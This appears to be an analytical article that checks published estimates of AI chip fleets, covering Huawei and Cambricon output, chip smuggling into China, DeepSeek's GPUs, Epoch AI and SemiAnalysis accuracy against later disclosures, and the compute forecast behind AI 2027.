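| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker |
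| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

SemiAnalysis was roughly right about Chinese HBM, since Epoch's estimate of 240,000 chips with domestic HBM is close to the low end of its range. But it was wrong to treat HBM as a hard limit. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory and dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei designed the 950PR to use slower memory for the stage of inference in which a model reads its input, where memory speed matters less.

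SemiAnalysis's own figures also allowed for more 910Cs. It estimated that China had acquired 13 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. If a 910B needs half as much memory as a 910C, Huawei's shipments in 2024 and 2025 used enough for about 1 million 910Cs. The remaining memory would supply about 600,000 more, which is above Epoch's 430,000, though other Chinese chipmakers may have used some of it.

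The Wall Street Journal also reported 1.5 million, as the number Huawei expected to ship. This is only weak confirmation of Epoch's total, because both figures come partly from Huawei's plans. Half of Epoch's total is the 750,000 that Huawei was aiming for, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts 2.12 million high-end chips in 2026 from all Chinese vendors, with Huawei taking more than half. It puts growth at 136%, which implies only about 900,000 in 2025, barely more than IDC gives Huawei alone. DIGITIMES must be using a narrower definition of "high-end", so its forecast can't be compared with IDC's count.

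### Cambricon, which publishes its sales

Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer with shares listed in Shanghai, is much easier to estimate. Its annual report gives 117,436 units sold in 2025. The total includes small chips for devices outside data centres, known as edge chips, so Epoch has to remove those:

1. The report states that production grew 409.84% to 127,673 units and that sales grew 201.57%. Working backwards, Cambricon made about 25,000 units in 2024 and sold about 38,900.
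2. Epoch treats the 25,000 as Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's AI chip, because outside analysts had counted 25,000 to 26,000 of them. It assigns the other 13,900 units sold to edge chips.
3. Edge revenue in 2024 was 6.54 million yuan, or about 471 yuan per chip.
4. At the same price, 2025's edge revenue of 3.39 million yuan means about 7,200 edge chips.

117,436 − 7,204 = 110,232 Siyuan 590s

The second step is uncertain because the 25,000 units produced presumably included some edge chips, and Cambricon may have sold AI chips from stock. But the error can't be large, since the answer would be 117,436 with no edge chips and about 103,000 with twice as many. IDC's figure of around 116,000 is within that range, though IDC may have got it from Cambricon.

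The chip's speed is now less certain than the number sold. Epoch uses a press report that the chip performs 512 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 0.26 H100e. At that speed, 110,000 chips equal about 28,500 H100e. Another source gives 345 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the 8-bit speed is double that, the total rises to about 38,000 H100e.

Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, sold about 265,000 chips by IDC's count, more than twice as many as Cambricon. ChinaTalk rates T-Head's chips at only 0.15 H100e each. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of ChinaTalk's 904,000 domestic H100e. SemiAnalysis's and Bernstein's chip mixes for Huawei in 2025 differ by about 115,000 H100e, which is more than ChinaTalk's total for any other Chinese designer.

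### Smuggled chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so estimators extrapolate from known cases. The first prominent estimate came from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Their median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, and they thought anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand was possible.

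Grunewald and Fist relied on reporting by six news outlets and 132 listings on Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they called those data patchy and likely unreliable. The documented cases were much smaller. In his *Written Testimony* to the House science committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen cited interviews with eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of more than $100 million in completed H100 deals. One reported order was for 2,400 H100s at $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, the eight networks' combined minimum of $800 million would buy 16,000 chips, about a ninth of the median.

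Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates to put the total for 2024 and 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The first starts from a list of alleged smuggling cases, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up 89% of that. US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, but the indictment explicitly says only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia found about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has publicly shown where the other 50,000 are. Epoch discounts both cases for this uncertainty, then divides the total by the share of smuggling that it thinks has come to light. With a central value of 25% for that share, it gets 530,000 H100e.

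The 25% detection rate is the weakest number in the calculation. Epoch bases it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and there is no obvious reason chip smuggling should match them. The same cases would imply about 265,000 H100e if half of all smuggling had come to light, and about 1.3 million if only a tenth had.

Epoch's other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells, as CNAS did. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The middle values, about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips, give 120,000 chips, but a few very large sellers could make the total much higher. Epoch then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use these sellers. Over both years this method gives 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

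Averaging the two estimates gives a narrower interval than either has alone. The narrower interval would be justified if the estimates were independent, but they share five cases and rely heavily on the same newspapers. The true uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The table gives the published estimates in H100e, with 90% intervals.

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
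| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Uses CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | none | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | none | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk's total contains a small unit error. Zakaria counted CNAS's 140,000 chips for 2024 as 140,000 H100e, but about a third of them were A100s, which are much slower. Converting them correctly gives 103,000 H100e and lowers his total to 415,000. A single case also raised his 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000, because he increased his lower bound for smuggling after the Supermicro accusations became public.

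Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the missing $3.2 billion was all AI servers, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e at the Supermicro case's ratio of dollars to H100e. Trade records can also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, and some of these servers may already be in Epoch's list of cases. Still, the gap makes the lowest estimates harder to believe.

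### Compute rented abroad

Chinese companies can generally rent advanced chips in other countries without breaking US rules, and estimates based on ownership leave those chips out of China's total. ChinaTalk's figure of 1.03 million H100e is the largest and least certain part of its total.

Zakaria listed known projects, gave each a range and added a multiplier for the ones he hadn't found. The biggest variable is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in Southeast Asia. He asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese customers, and none would tell him. His median is about as large as Oracle's fleet at the end of 2025.

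He also doubted that Chinese developers could use this capacity for large training runs, citing the delay in sending data over long distances. That seems wrong, because training happens inside one data centre, and Patel and colleagues report that ByteDance trained its Seed models in the United States, on an American cloud. China's limits on sending data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

Counting the rented chips both in China's total and in the cloud companies' fleets would inflate the world total by about 5%.

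### DeepSeek's fleet

The best-known argument about a Chinese company's chips came from comparing a fleet with a single training run. In December 2024 DeepSeek published a technical report on its V3 model. It stated that the final training run had taken 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, which is about 57 days. DeepSeek multiplied the hours by an assumed rental price:

2.788 million × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

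When DeepSeek's R1 model caused technology shares to fall in January 2025, many commentators treated $5.6 million as the cost of building the company's AI, although the report had stated that this figure left out earlier research and experiments.

SemiAnalysis replied at the end of that month with an estimate that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, had access to about 50,000 Hopper GPUs and had spent around $1.6 billion on servers. This estimate and DeepSeek's figure could both be true, because the training run needed only 2,048 chips, about 4% of the estimated fleet, but many people took the estimate as proof that DeepSeek had lied. Buying those 2,048 H800s at about $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million, eleven times the reported rental cost.

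Some reports described the 50,000 Hopper chips as H100s, but SemiAnalysis's count was about 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. If an H800 counts as one H100e and an H20 as 0.15, the total is about 24,500 H100e.

In June 2025, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to large volumes of H100s. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. That September, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000 and used 512 H800s. In the supplementary material, DeepSeek acknowledged that it also owned A100s, which it had used for preparatory experiments.

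According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek also tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. None of these disclosures gave a total number of chips, and nobody has confirmed or refuted SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000.

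## How far off the estimates have been

Most fleet estimates, like the one for DeepSeek, have no company figure to check them against. A few can be checked because the company later published a number. Jensen Huang gave cumulative totals for two generations of Nvidia chips in late 2025, and Amazon gave a count of its Trainium2 chips in February 2026. SpaceX's amended prospectus (*S-1/A*) of June 2026 includes chip counts for the Colossus data centres.

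The estimates tested here come mainly from Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains the first version of Epoch's sales database, which went public in January 2026. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) describes what SemiAnalysis could see of that site from above. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the estimate was too high.

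| Quantity | Estimate | Later figure | Ratio | How well the two match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 chips, end of 2025 | 2.5 million, You and colleagues, January 2026 | Over 1.4 million, Amazon, February 2026 | 1.8 | Dates five weeks apart |
| Trainium2 chips made in 2025 | 1.1–1.4 million, Morgan Stanley, February 2025 | About 1.1 million, four-fifths of Amazon's total | 1.0–1.3 | Packaged chips against delivered ones |
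| Hopper GPUs sold outside China to October 2025 | 4.3 million, Epoch AI | 4 million, Nvidia | 1.08 | Same scope, but the estimate is partly fitted |
| Blackwell GPUs sold outside China to October 2025 | 2.54 million, Epoch AI | 3 million, Nvidia | 0.85 | Same scope |
| Average price of a Hopper GPU | $24,000, SemiAnalysis, 2024 | $25,000, Nvidia, late 2025 | 0.96 | One year against the whole generation |
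| First cluster at Colossus 2 | 110,000 GB200s, Ontiveros and colleagues, September 2025 | About 110,000, SpaceX, June 2026 | 1.0 | Room for chips against chips running |
| Power running at Abilene, April 2026 | 600 megawatts, Epoch AI | About 300 megawatts, from an Oracle post | 2.0 | Both facility power |
| Anthropic's compute bill, 2025 | $6.8 billion, The Information | $7.33 billion, Anthropic's prospectus | 0.93 | The prospectus may include more |
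| Huawei AI chips shipped in 2025 | 805,000, SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 812,000, IDC, April 2026 | 0.99 | IDC's count is itself an estimate |

### Trainium2, 1.8 times too high

You, Somala and Edelman started from two Amazon campuses that serve Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. From satellite images and Amazon's statements, they put 1 million Trainium2 chips at the first and about 300,000 at the second. They then judged that the two campuses held about half of all the Trainium2s in existence:

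1.3 million ÷ 0.52 ≈ 2.5 million

The plausible range was 2 to 3 million chips, with no probability attached. On 5 February 2026 Amazon said it had "1.4 million chips landed", far below that range. Epoch AI's public figure stayed too high by a factor of 1.8 for more than six weeks, until it corrected its database on 23 March.

The ambiguity in Amazon's statement can't explain the gap. "Landed" could mean delivered or already running, and the count is from early February rather than the end of December. Epoch AI suggests a margin of about 10% for these ambiguities, which would bring the count to at most 1.54 million.

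Both numbers in the division were wrong. Amazon had confirmed nearly 500,000 chips at the Indiana campus by October 2025 and planned to reach 1 million by the end of the year, and the estimate treated the plan as accomplished. Epoch AI now puts about 714,000 there at the end of December and 320,000 in Mississippi, for a total of 1.03 million. That is 74% of Amazon's 1.4 million. The site count was therefore 1.26 times too high and the assumed share 1.42 times too low, and the errors multiplied:

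1.26 × 1.42 ≈ 1.79

Anthropic's share of Trainium2 chips was always a guess, because nobody outside Amazon knew how many chips Amazon kept for its own products. The evidence suggested a share above half, since SemiAnalysis described Anthropic as the only large outside user and Amazon's Trainium2 rental revenue had grown 150% in the quarter after the campuses opened. If the share could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, 1.3 million chips at the two sites imply a total of 1.4 to 2.6 million. That range would have come close to including the true figure, even with the inflated site count.

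A better estimate was available at the time. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley used Amazon's share of TSMC's packaging capacity to forecast production of 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2s that year. SemiAnalysis had published a chart in which 2025 production was about four times that of 2024. Adding a quarter to the bank's forecast to cover 2024 gives 1.4 to 1.75 million for the two years. You and colleagues cited both sources, but wrote that the bank's forecast now looked like an underestimate.

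The packaging method did better because it covers Amazon's whole output, so it doesn't require guessing the share at any site. It was also partly lucky, since the bank was forecasting most of a year ahead, Amazon could have changed its orders, and chips packaged in December would not have arrived by the end of the month.

Epoch AI has since rebuilt the site-based model with lower site counts and wider ranges for the shares. The new version gives an estimate of 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. The true figure is near the bottom of that interval, but Epoch built this version after Amazon had disclosed it. Epoch now uses Amazon's number in its database.

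Epoch's estimates of Amazon's Trainium2 chips are still inconsistent. Its revised timeline shows Amazon receiving about 300,000 chips in 2024 and 450,000 in the first half of 2025, a total of 750,000. But Epoch also estimates that the two campuses alone had 750,000 by mid-2025, which leaves none for Amazon's own products or for the capacity Anthropic had before the campuses opened. Either the mid-2025 site count is too high or Amazon received its chips earlier than Epoch assumes.

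### Nvidia's totals

The Nvidia comparison looks far better. The model's total of 6.84 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs is only 2% below Huang's 7 million. In computing power it is about 7% low, because it has too many of the slower chips and too few of the faster ones:

4.3 + 2.54 × 2.53 ≈ 10.7 million H100e, against 4 + 3 × 2.53 ≈ 11.6 million

However, the Hopper figure is a weak test of the method because Epoch AI raised the Hopper prices in its model partly to bring the result closer to Nvidia's count. Epoch didn't publish how far the model had exceeded that count before the change, so outsiders can't tell how accurate the method would have been if Epoch hadn't used Nvidia's count to adjust it.

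Blackwell is a better test because Epoch took those prices from market reports and didn't fit them to Huang's count. Huang counted 6 million dies, or 3 million GPUs at two dies each. The model's estimate of 2.54 million GPUs is 15% lower. That gap is too big to be rounding, since even 5.5 million dies would make 2.75 million GPUs.

The model may assign some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. The 300,000 extra Hoppers are worth about $9 billion, which would buy roughly 220,000 GPUs at Epoch's Blackwell prices, about half of the number missing. But Nvidia's quarterly remarks on the revenue split between the two were fairly specific, which limits how much the model could have misassigned.

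The model's price may also be too high. It in effect divides about $100 billion in revenue by an average of $39,000 per Blackwell. An average of about $33,000, the bottom of the range Epoch uses for the GB200, would give 3 million GPUs. If this is the cause, the error will recur in every later quarter of Blackwell sales. Epoch decided that the two totals were close enough and did not explain the difference.

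### Colossus in SpaceX's filing

Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2 on 22 August 2025 and estimated their capacity at about 200 megawatts, enough for roughly 110,000 GB200s. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists 121 chillers on 8 September and also gives 200 megawatts. SpaceX reported in its prospectus a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s with about 210 megawatts of compute power.

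This estimate was a success, and readers could have checked it when it appeared. Dividing 200 megawatts by 110,000 GPUs gives about 1,820 watts each, very close to Epoch's rating of 1,833 watts per GPU for a GB200 server. It helped that the building held only one chip model and that the analysts had identified it correctly.

In its filing, SpaceX calculates power by multiplying the number of GPUs installed by their "all-in power draw", which leaves out cooling and electrical losses. For the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1, it reports about 130 megawatts, or 1,300 watts each, which is close to an H100 server's rated power per GPU. Epoch AI gives 139 megawatts, 7% more for the same number of chips, probably because it includes other computing equipment.

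SpaceX also reported 1.0 gigawatt for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together on 31 March 2026, which is more than the total for the known clusters. At SpaceX's figures for watts per chip, the 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells at Colossus 1 draw about 320 megawatts, and the two clusters it describes as online at Colossus 2 draw 430 megawatts. The remaining 250 megawatts would be enough for about 125,000 more GB300s.

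The likely explanation is that SpaceX counts installed GPUs and had already installed part of its next phase, which will add at least 220,000 GB300s. Epoch doesn't count that phase until June. An analyst who took the 1.0 gigawatt as the capacity running at the end of March would probably overestimate it by about a third.

Satellite images also cast doubt on xAI's claim that its Colossus 2 site had reached 1 gigawatt. In January 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported imagery that suggested only 350 megawatts of cooling there. Subtracting Colossus 1 from the total in SpaceX's filing leaves less than 700 megawatts for Colossus 2 more than two months after the claim, even counting hardware not yet running.

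Epoch AI's forecast for Colossus 2 was less accurate than its image analysis. In November 2025 Epoch expected the site to have 1.4 million H100e in 2026. By August 2026 it estimated 1.11 million and expected the next large addition in February 2027. Epoch now bases its Colossus estimates on SpaceX's chip counts, so future agreement between the two will not be evidence that the estimates are accurate.

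### Spending, power and chip types

The Information was close on Anthropic's 2025 compute bill. Its figure of $6.8 billion was 7% below the $7.33 billion in Anthropic's prospectus. Epoch AI had allowed for an error of about 20% either way, and the filed figure is within its range of $5.7 billion to $8.2 billion.

The higher bill only partly resolves the conflict between Anthropic's spending and its estimated power. If spending grew smoothly from $2.5 billion in 2024 to $7.33 billion in 2025, it had reached a rate of about $12 billion a year by the end of December. At the $1.70 per H100e-hour implied for OpenAI, that pays for about 800,000 H100e, compared with 720,000 using the press figure. Epoch's estimate is 1.19 million, and the low end of its interval is 842,000. The estimate can be right only if Anthropic paid about $1.15 per H100e-hour or its spending jumped late in the year.

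Epoch AI overestimated how many buildings were in use at OpenAI's Abilene campus. It had expected the campus to reach 600 megawatts of total power by 1 April 2026, but a post by Oracle on 22 April implied that 200 megawatts of computing equipment was running, or about 300 megawatts with cooling. Epoch then cut its estimate from four buildings to two and moved the expected start of the next two to late May.

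A later Epoch entry for Abilene also changes the check on CoreWeave's fleet. That check used 590 megawatts of IT power for Abilene's 510,000 H100e, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, an automatic log of revisions, lists 509,000 H100e on 421 megawatts. The 590 was almost certainly facility power, because it is 1.4 times the 421, and 1.4 is Epoch's usual allowance for cooling and other overhead. On 421 megawatts, Abilene has about 1,210 H100e per megawatt instead of 864. Applying that ratio to the 490 megawatts that CoreWeave added in 2025 gives a fleet of about 840,000 H100e, above Epoch's estimate of 781,000, whereas the earlier check had suggested 673,000.

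An estimate can assume the wrong chip type even when its power figure is right. On 6 November 2026 Epoch cut its estimate for a Huawei data centre in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts. Epoch had assumed that the site held only Ascend 910Cs and now lists four chip models there, including 84,000 of Nvidia's slow H20s.

SemiAnalysis has a good record on the few numbers that can be checked. Its 2024 estimate of the price of a Hopper GPU was within 4% of the average that Huang gave a year later. It listed about 230,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, and Anthropic's 2026 deal to rent the whole site covered more than 220,000. Its Huawei total for 2025 matched IDC's, but its forecast that Huawei's output would fall in 2026 looks wrong.

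Omdia's estimate that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of its own chips in 2024 is harder to defend. Amazon's later total and the SemiAnalysis production chart together imply about 300,000 Trainium2s that year, so roughly 1 million of Omdia's total would have to be older Trainium and Inferentia chips. The same chart implies only about 200,000 of those. No disclosure settles which is right, but Epoch AI notes that the older chips are so slow that even a million would provide only about 20% of the computing power in Amazon's own chips.

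Epoch AI's estimate of Meta's chip stock may be too high. Meta forecast that it would have 600,000 H100e at the end of 2024. Epoch estimates 603,000 in Nvidia chips alone and treats the two figures as a match. But with AMD chips, Epoch's total is 829,000, with an interval of 658,000 to 1.05 million. If Meta's forecast covered all its chips and was accurate, Epoch's total is 38% too high and the true value is below the interval.

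### What a 90% interval covers

If Epoch sets its 90% intervals well, about nine in ten should contain the true value, but too few disclosures exist to check this. Even perfectly set intervals would have about a one-in-three chance of missing at least once in four independent tests (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34).

Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2s fell well below the estimated range of 2 to 3 million. If that range had been a 90% interval, with errors that follow a bell curve on a log scale, 1.4 million would be about 4.5 standard deviations below the centre. A miss that large should happen less than once in 100,000 attempts, so the range was too narrow for almost any confidence level its creators could have intended.

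Ranges from the same publisher can also have different probabilities. Epoch's chip counts for individual data centres usually have an 80% interval that extends a factor of 1.5 either side of the central estimate. Converting it to a 90% interval widens the factor to about 1.7. For the Mississippi campus, with a central estimate of 320,000 Trainium2s, the 80% interval is 213,000 to 480,000 and the 90% interval is 190,000 to 540,000. A reader who compares an 80% interval directly with a 90% one will overestimate the precision of the first.

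An interval reflects only the uncertainties that the estimator included in the calculation. In the Trainium2 case, a Monte Carlo model that assumed a share of 45% to 55% would have produced an interval that missed the true figure by almost as much as the original estimate did.

The treatment of deployment lag is another example. Epoch AI lets the typical lag vary between half a quarter and two quarters, but gives every chip in a single run the same lag. When sales are growing fast, this can undercount the chips that are running, as Epoch itself points out. Suppose sellers had delivered 6 million H100e a year ago and 20 million by now, and that two-thirds of chips wait a year while the rest start at once. With one uniform lag of a year, 6 million are running. With the true spread, the figure is

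6 × ⅔ + 20 × ⅓ ≈ 10.7 million

Industry-wide problems add an error in the other direction. In early 2025, overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations by months, even after cloud companies had received the servers. Such delays affect all buyers at once, so the errors for different companies don't average out.

### When several analysts agree

Agreement between analysts is good evidence only if they started from different observations. Suppose three analysts each have a typical error of 20%. If their errors are independent, the average of the three has a typical error of about 12%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, because the analysts rely on much the same material, the average has an error of about 19%:

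20% × √((1 + 2 × 0.8) ÷ 3) ≈ 18.6%

In that case the second and third analysts add almost nothing.

Estimates in this field often share sources. Epoch's databases use SemiAnalysis for the price of GB200 racks, the growth of Trainium production, most of the count of Huawei's 910Cs, and the rental prices used to convert a developer's spending into a number of chips. SemiAnalysis' models also inform Epoch's guess about how Meta divides its compute. The two firms' figures on these points are therefore not fully independent, even when they agree. ChinaTalk took most of its count of legally sold chips from Epoch.

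In February 2025 Reuters reported analysts' estimates that Nvidia had shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024 for more than $12 billion, or about $12,000 each. Epoch set its H20 price partly from that report, at a middle value of $12,200. Its revenue calculation then gives about 1.06 million chips for Nvidia's fiscal year, which is close to the analysts' estimate because Epoch drew on their price.

Estimates are better supported when the evidence is of different kinds, such as the chillers at Colossus 2 and the GPU count in SpaceX's prospectus. OpenAI's position as the largest user also has some outside support. Nvidia wrote in its annual report that one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, had contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI is about 13% of the more than 13 million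 H100e that Nvidia had sold by then. Nvidia gave no percentage, so this supports the ranking but can't confirm the estimate.

### Why world totals are firmer than company totals

The Trainium2 correction removed 1.1 million chips, or about 720,000 H100e. That is 29% of the 2.5 million H100e that Epoch now assigns to Amazon, but less than 4% of the world's 20 million. The January 2026 revision of the TPU mix raised the estimate of Google's TPU computing power by 36%. A revision of that size accounts for about 1 million of the 3.7 million H100e of TPUs that Epoch now assigns to Google, or a fifth of Google's fleet. The two revisions partly offset each other, so together they change the world total by less than 2%.

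Nvidia's revenue also fixes the total that analysts divide among its customers, so counting 300,000 too many chips for Microsoft means counting 300,000 too few for the others combined. Each further division adds uncertainty. The top of Epoch's 90% interval is 1.4 times the bottom for Google's whole fleet and 2.5 times the bottom for DeepMind, which uses part of that fleet.

World totals are still vulnerable to errors that affect most chips at once. Nvidia accounts for about two-thirds of the world's rated capacity, so overestimating prices by 10% across its whole range would make the world total about 6% too low. Estimates of how many chips are actually running are also subject to uncertainty about the deployment lag, and that uncertainty is far larger.

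### What open and paid estimates let a reader check

The Trainium2 mistake is easy to analyze because Epoch published its site counts, assumed share and reasoning. A reader can replace one assumption and see how much the result changes.

Nobody outside SemiAnalysis and its clients can check its Trainium2 estimate in the same way, because the firm has published how fast production grew but not the number of chips. The estimate may have been right, and the clients may know that. The successes that a firm chooses to publicise are also a biased sample. Ontiveros and colleagues advertise that the data centre model "called the Oracle deals many months ahead of the announcement", but readers have no list of the predictions that were wrong.

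There is still a strong case for using private information. Companies seldom publish which chip is in a building or when a factory switches products, but suppliers and engineers often know. Epoch has depended on such people to correct its own estimates. It revised its TPU estimates after advice from experts it doesn't name. An industry expert also told Epoch that it had counted the wrong buildings at Meta's Prometheus campus, and Epoch cut its estimate of the finished site from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e. Satellite images and published accounts probably wouldn't have revealed either mistake.

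SemiAnalysis collects this sort of information full time and had the Colossus 2 chip count about nine months before SpaceX disclosed it. That may be worth paying for if an investor needs the best guess today. But when a policy paper quotes a paid figure, its readers don't get the ranges and assumptions they need to judge it. Readers can check the reasoning behind an open estimate, but not always the facts, because some of its inputs also come from anonymous experts or paid research.

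### Judging a published fleet figure

1. Find out what the number counts: chips or H100e, and sold, owned, operational or used compute. Then find the date it describes, which may be months before the date of the article.
2. Look for the last hard fact behind it, such as a revenue figure, a company's chip count or a number of cooling units. Check whether that fact was a result or only a plan.
3. List the guesses between the hard fact and the final number. Change the weakest one to the highest and lowest values that seem reasonable, and work out the answer again. A guessed share of a total deserves the most suspicion.
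4. For power figures, establish whether they cover the computing equipment or the whole site, and how the estimator knows which chips are inside.
5. Search for a company disclosure newer than the estimate. If the two agree, check that the estimator hadn't already used the disclosure as an input.
6. Trace any supporting estimates back to their sources, and count those that share a source as one.
7. Compare the result with a limit from a different method, such as packaging capacity, the company's capex or the power at its sites.
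8. Check what probability the published range carries and which assumptions it holds fixed. If there is no range and the calculation includes a guessed share, allow for an error of a factor of two.

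## What the errors do to forecasts

Most forecasts of AI compute multiply a fleet estimate by a growth rate. A wrong starting figure distorts the forecast much less than a wrong growth rate, so the size of an error often matters less than whether it changes over time.

### Errors in level and errors in growth

Suppose an estimator counts 1.8 times too many chips every year. The factor cancels when the estimator divides one year's figure by the previous year's, so the growth rate comes out right. The forecast still reaches any given total too early, by however long the fleet takes to grow 1.8-fold:

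7 months × log₂ 1.8 ≈ 6 months

Epoch AI measured average growth of 3.3 times a year in the world's AI computing capacity since 2022, which means capacity doubled about every seven months. At 2.25 times a year, the fleet doubles in about 10 months, and the same error shifts the forecast date by nearly 9 months.

Now suppose the estimate starts out right and drifts to 30% too high over two years. The drift multiplies measured growth by the square root of 1.3:

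3.3 × √1.3 ≈ 3.8 times a year

An analyst who carries that rate forward for three more years gets an estimate 1.9 times the true fleet size. The starting figure is 30% too high, and the excess growth raises the estimate by another 48%.

Errors often drift because chip generations change. If an analyst assumes too high a price for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the 2024 total is only slightly too low because Nvidia had sold few of them by then, but the undercount grows each quarter as Blackwell replaces Hopper. Leaving out old chips also makes the fleet seem to have grown faster than it did, because the missing quantity stays the same while the fleet grows.

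The 3.3-fold annual growth rate is uncertain. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's January finding, gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 times a year. Over three years, the low end multiplies the fleet by 20 and the high end by 69. That interval describes past growth and doesn't account for changes in the trend. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions grew about 6-fold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, but have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the most recent year that Epoch measured. A fleet of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would reach about 218 million by the end of 2027 if it grew 3.3-fold a year, and about 135 million if it grew 2.6-fold.

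Errors also shift forecasts for a single company more than forecasts for the world. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than 15 million H100e. The Trainium2 error inflated that total by about 5%, which shifts a forecast by two weeks. The same error overstated Amazon's fleet by about 29%, which shifts a forecast by two and a half months at the same pace of growth.

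### The AI 2027 compute forecast

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes AI companies automating their own research during 2027. Its compute figures come from *Compute Forecast* by Dean (2025), who expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25x per year and reach 100 million H100e by December 2027. He assumed that chip efficiency would grow 1.35x per year and that packaging and high-bandwidth memory would limit production growth to 1.65x per year, for combined growth of about 2.2x.

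The table compares his path with figures derived from Epoch AI's estimates. The two earliest figures come from Epoch's statements that the stock tripled in 2025 and that additions that year were 2.7 times those of 2024. The last two assume that sellers added 4 million H100e in the final quarter of 2025 and that quarterly additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

| End of year | Dean, April 2025 | From Epoch's estimates |
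|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 million | just under 2 million |
| 2024 | 8.5 million | about 7 million |
| 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | about 50 million, projected |
| 2027 | 100 million | about 120 million, projected |

The two columns use slightly different units. Dean's H100e is based on total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. He also leaves out chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's performance, such as the H20 and Google's TPU v5e, while Epoch counts them. But Dean's and Epoch's ratings agree closely for most chips, and H20s make up only about 1% of Epoch's total, so the definitions explain little of the difference between the columns.

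Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 was only 10% below Epoch's figure, partly because two errors offset each other. By Epoch's numbers, he started 2025 with too many chips but expected too little growth that year, 2.1-fold instead of 3-fold. Both put 2024's additions at about 5 million, so their disagreement about the starting stock is over older chips. Epoch's data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers. If Dean is right about the older chips, adding them to Epoch's figures would cut growth in 2025 from 3-fold to about 2.5-fold.

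The forecast looks good so far. In the table's projection, the sellers' total passes 100 million H100e in early October 2027, almost three months before Dean's date. If quarterly additions only double each year from here, the total passes that mark in January 2028. Counting only chips that are switched on would delay either date by about three months.

The scenario then turns the stock of chips into training runs. For a model in training from July 2025 to February 2026, Dean gave the leading company 9% of 18 million H100e and assumed that it used 40% of its chips for training:

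18 million × 0.09 × 0.40 ≈ 650,000 H100e

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, and the eight months contain about 21 million seconds. At 30% utilisation, the run takes about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, which is Dean's figure. Replacing his 1.6 million H100e for the leading company with Epoch's 1.74 million for OpenAI raises the result by 7%. Dean uses 40% utilisation elsewhere in the forecast, which would raise the result by a third.

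The prediction probably failed for a different reason. The AI Futures Project judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that compute growth was mostly on pace, but thought that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It stressed that it was very unsure. The size of a company's fleet is a poor guide to how much of it goes into a single run.

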